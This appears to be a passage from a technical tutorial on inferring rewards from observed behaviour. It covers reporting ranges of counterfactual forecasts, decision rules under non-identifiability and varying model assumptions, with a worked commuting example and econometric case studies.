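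Whether an error in an inferred reward matters depends on what the reward is used to predict, as a study of US farmland shows. Owners decide each year whether to plant crops, and switching has a cost. An earlier model had set some of the switching costs to zero for lack of information. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues used land prices as extra evidence about long-run value and rejected the assumption that these costs were zero. Both versions of the model gave the same estimate of how land use responds to a lasting change in crop returns. But when the cost of replanting rose, as it might under a tax on fertiliser, they predicted opposite changes in land use.

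### Reporting the range

If the compatible rewards lead to different answers, the analyst can report the lowest and highest. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that, under mild conditions, the possible values of a single number such as average welfare form an unbroken interval. A computer can find the ends of the interval by minimising and then maximising that number over all compatible rewards, so the analyst doesn't have to choose one.

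For the closed road, this interval runs from 0 to 100%, which is valid but useless. Assumptions much weaker than an anchor can shrink it. Suppose the analyst assumes only that travelling is never more pleasant in itself than staying put. As before, $d$ is how much better off the traveller is at work than at home.

| Assumption about immediate rewards | Possible values of $d$ | Forecast for the closed road |
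|---|---|---|
| None | Any | 0 to 100% |
| Setting out is no better than staying at home | 1.54 or more | 0 to 50% |
| Leaving work is no better than staying there | 2.44 or less | 31 to 100% |
| Both | 1.54 to 2.44 | 31 to 50% |

Her behaviour during the closure can now contradict the forecast. If she tries to set out on 80% of mornings, then at least one of the assumptions is wrong, or she isn't soft-optimal, or the closure has changed how she feels about setting out. An assistant could also use the range, but not the forecast, to recommend staying at home without knowing $d$, because under every reward in the last row, staying is at least as good for her as a pointless attempt to leave.

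Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues applied the method to a study of export subsidies. The original study had found that subsidies tied to export revenue gave the best net return and subsidies for the cost of starting to export gave the worst. That ranking holds under several weaker assumptions, but it depends on assuming that what a firm recovers when it stops exporting is the same in all circumstances. Without that assumption, subsidies for starting to export could give the best return. The method also widens the range to allow for sampling error, by repeating the analysis on many subsets of the data.

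A machine sometimes has to act even when compatible rewards call for different actions. Lazzati and Metelli sort the existing rules for doing so into three groups. Some methods pick any compatible reward, with no guarantee that it is the right one. Some minimise the largest possible loss, and others use the reward centroid to minimise the average loss. Minimising the largest loss requires limits on the rewards, and those limits can decide the result. If $d$ is between 0 and 5, this rule favours never trying to leave during the closure, which loses at most 13.9, over always trying, which loses at most 31.1. If $d$ could be as low as −5, never trying could lose 58.9, and the rule favours always trying instead.

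### Varying the assumptions

The range covers only rewards that fit under one set of assumptions about the person. The analyst should then change those assumptions, one at a time and together, and repeat the whole inference. When there are few trajectories, the analyst should vary the assumed starting state and horizon first, since either can reverse the sign of an inferred preference.

Changing the discount factor can greatly alter a single estimate without altering the range. With anchors of 0 for staying at home and 2 for staying at work, lowering the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.8 raises the forecast for the closure from 4% to 35%. The range stays at 31 to 50%, because the possible values of $d$ grow by just enough to offset the lower weight on the future.

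The range is also the same if she is Boltzmann-rational, because both models use the same exponential rule to turn value into choices. It changes if her mistakes have another source. Suppose she oversleeps on one morning in ten and stays at home regardless of her preference. She must then set out on 89% of the other mornings to reach the recorded 80%, and the same two assumptions give a forecast between 42 and 45%. An analyst who finds both accounts plausible should report 31 to 50%, since the narrower range depends on her oversleeping.

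No list of alternative models will include the way the person really chooses, and Skalse and Abate show that some small errors in a model can be harmless while others ruin the inference. A forecast may therefore be wrong even if it stays the same under every model tried. If it changes under a minor variation, it should not be used without more data.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
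| Good fit to the recorded trajectories, poor fit to held-out ones | Overfitting to a small sample | Compare held-out log loss with a stronger prior or more data |
| Equal held-out scores, different forecasts for a change | Non-identifiability | Compute the range of forecasts, or observe the person under a similar change |
| Small average error, bad behaviour from a newly trained policy | An error in states that the test data rarely cover, or failed training | See where the policy goes, and compare rewards there |
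| A preference that changes sign with the assumed start or horizon | Too few consistent trajectories | Repeat the inference for every plausible start and horizon |
| A forecast that moves sharply with an anchor or the discount factor | The assumption is doing the work of data | Replace the anchor with weaker assumptions and report the range |
| No single reward fits two environments | Different people, changed tastes or a wrong behavioural model | Fit each person and environment separately |
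| Behaviour that changes when the person learns a fact | A false belief mistaken for a preference | Infer again with the belief included |
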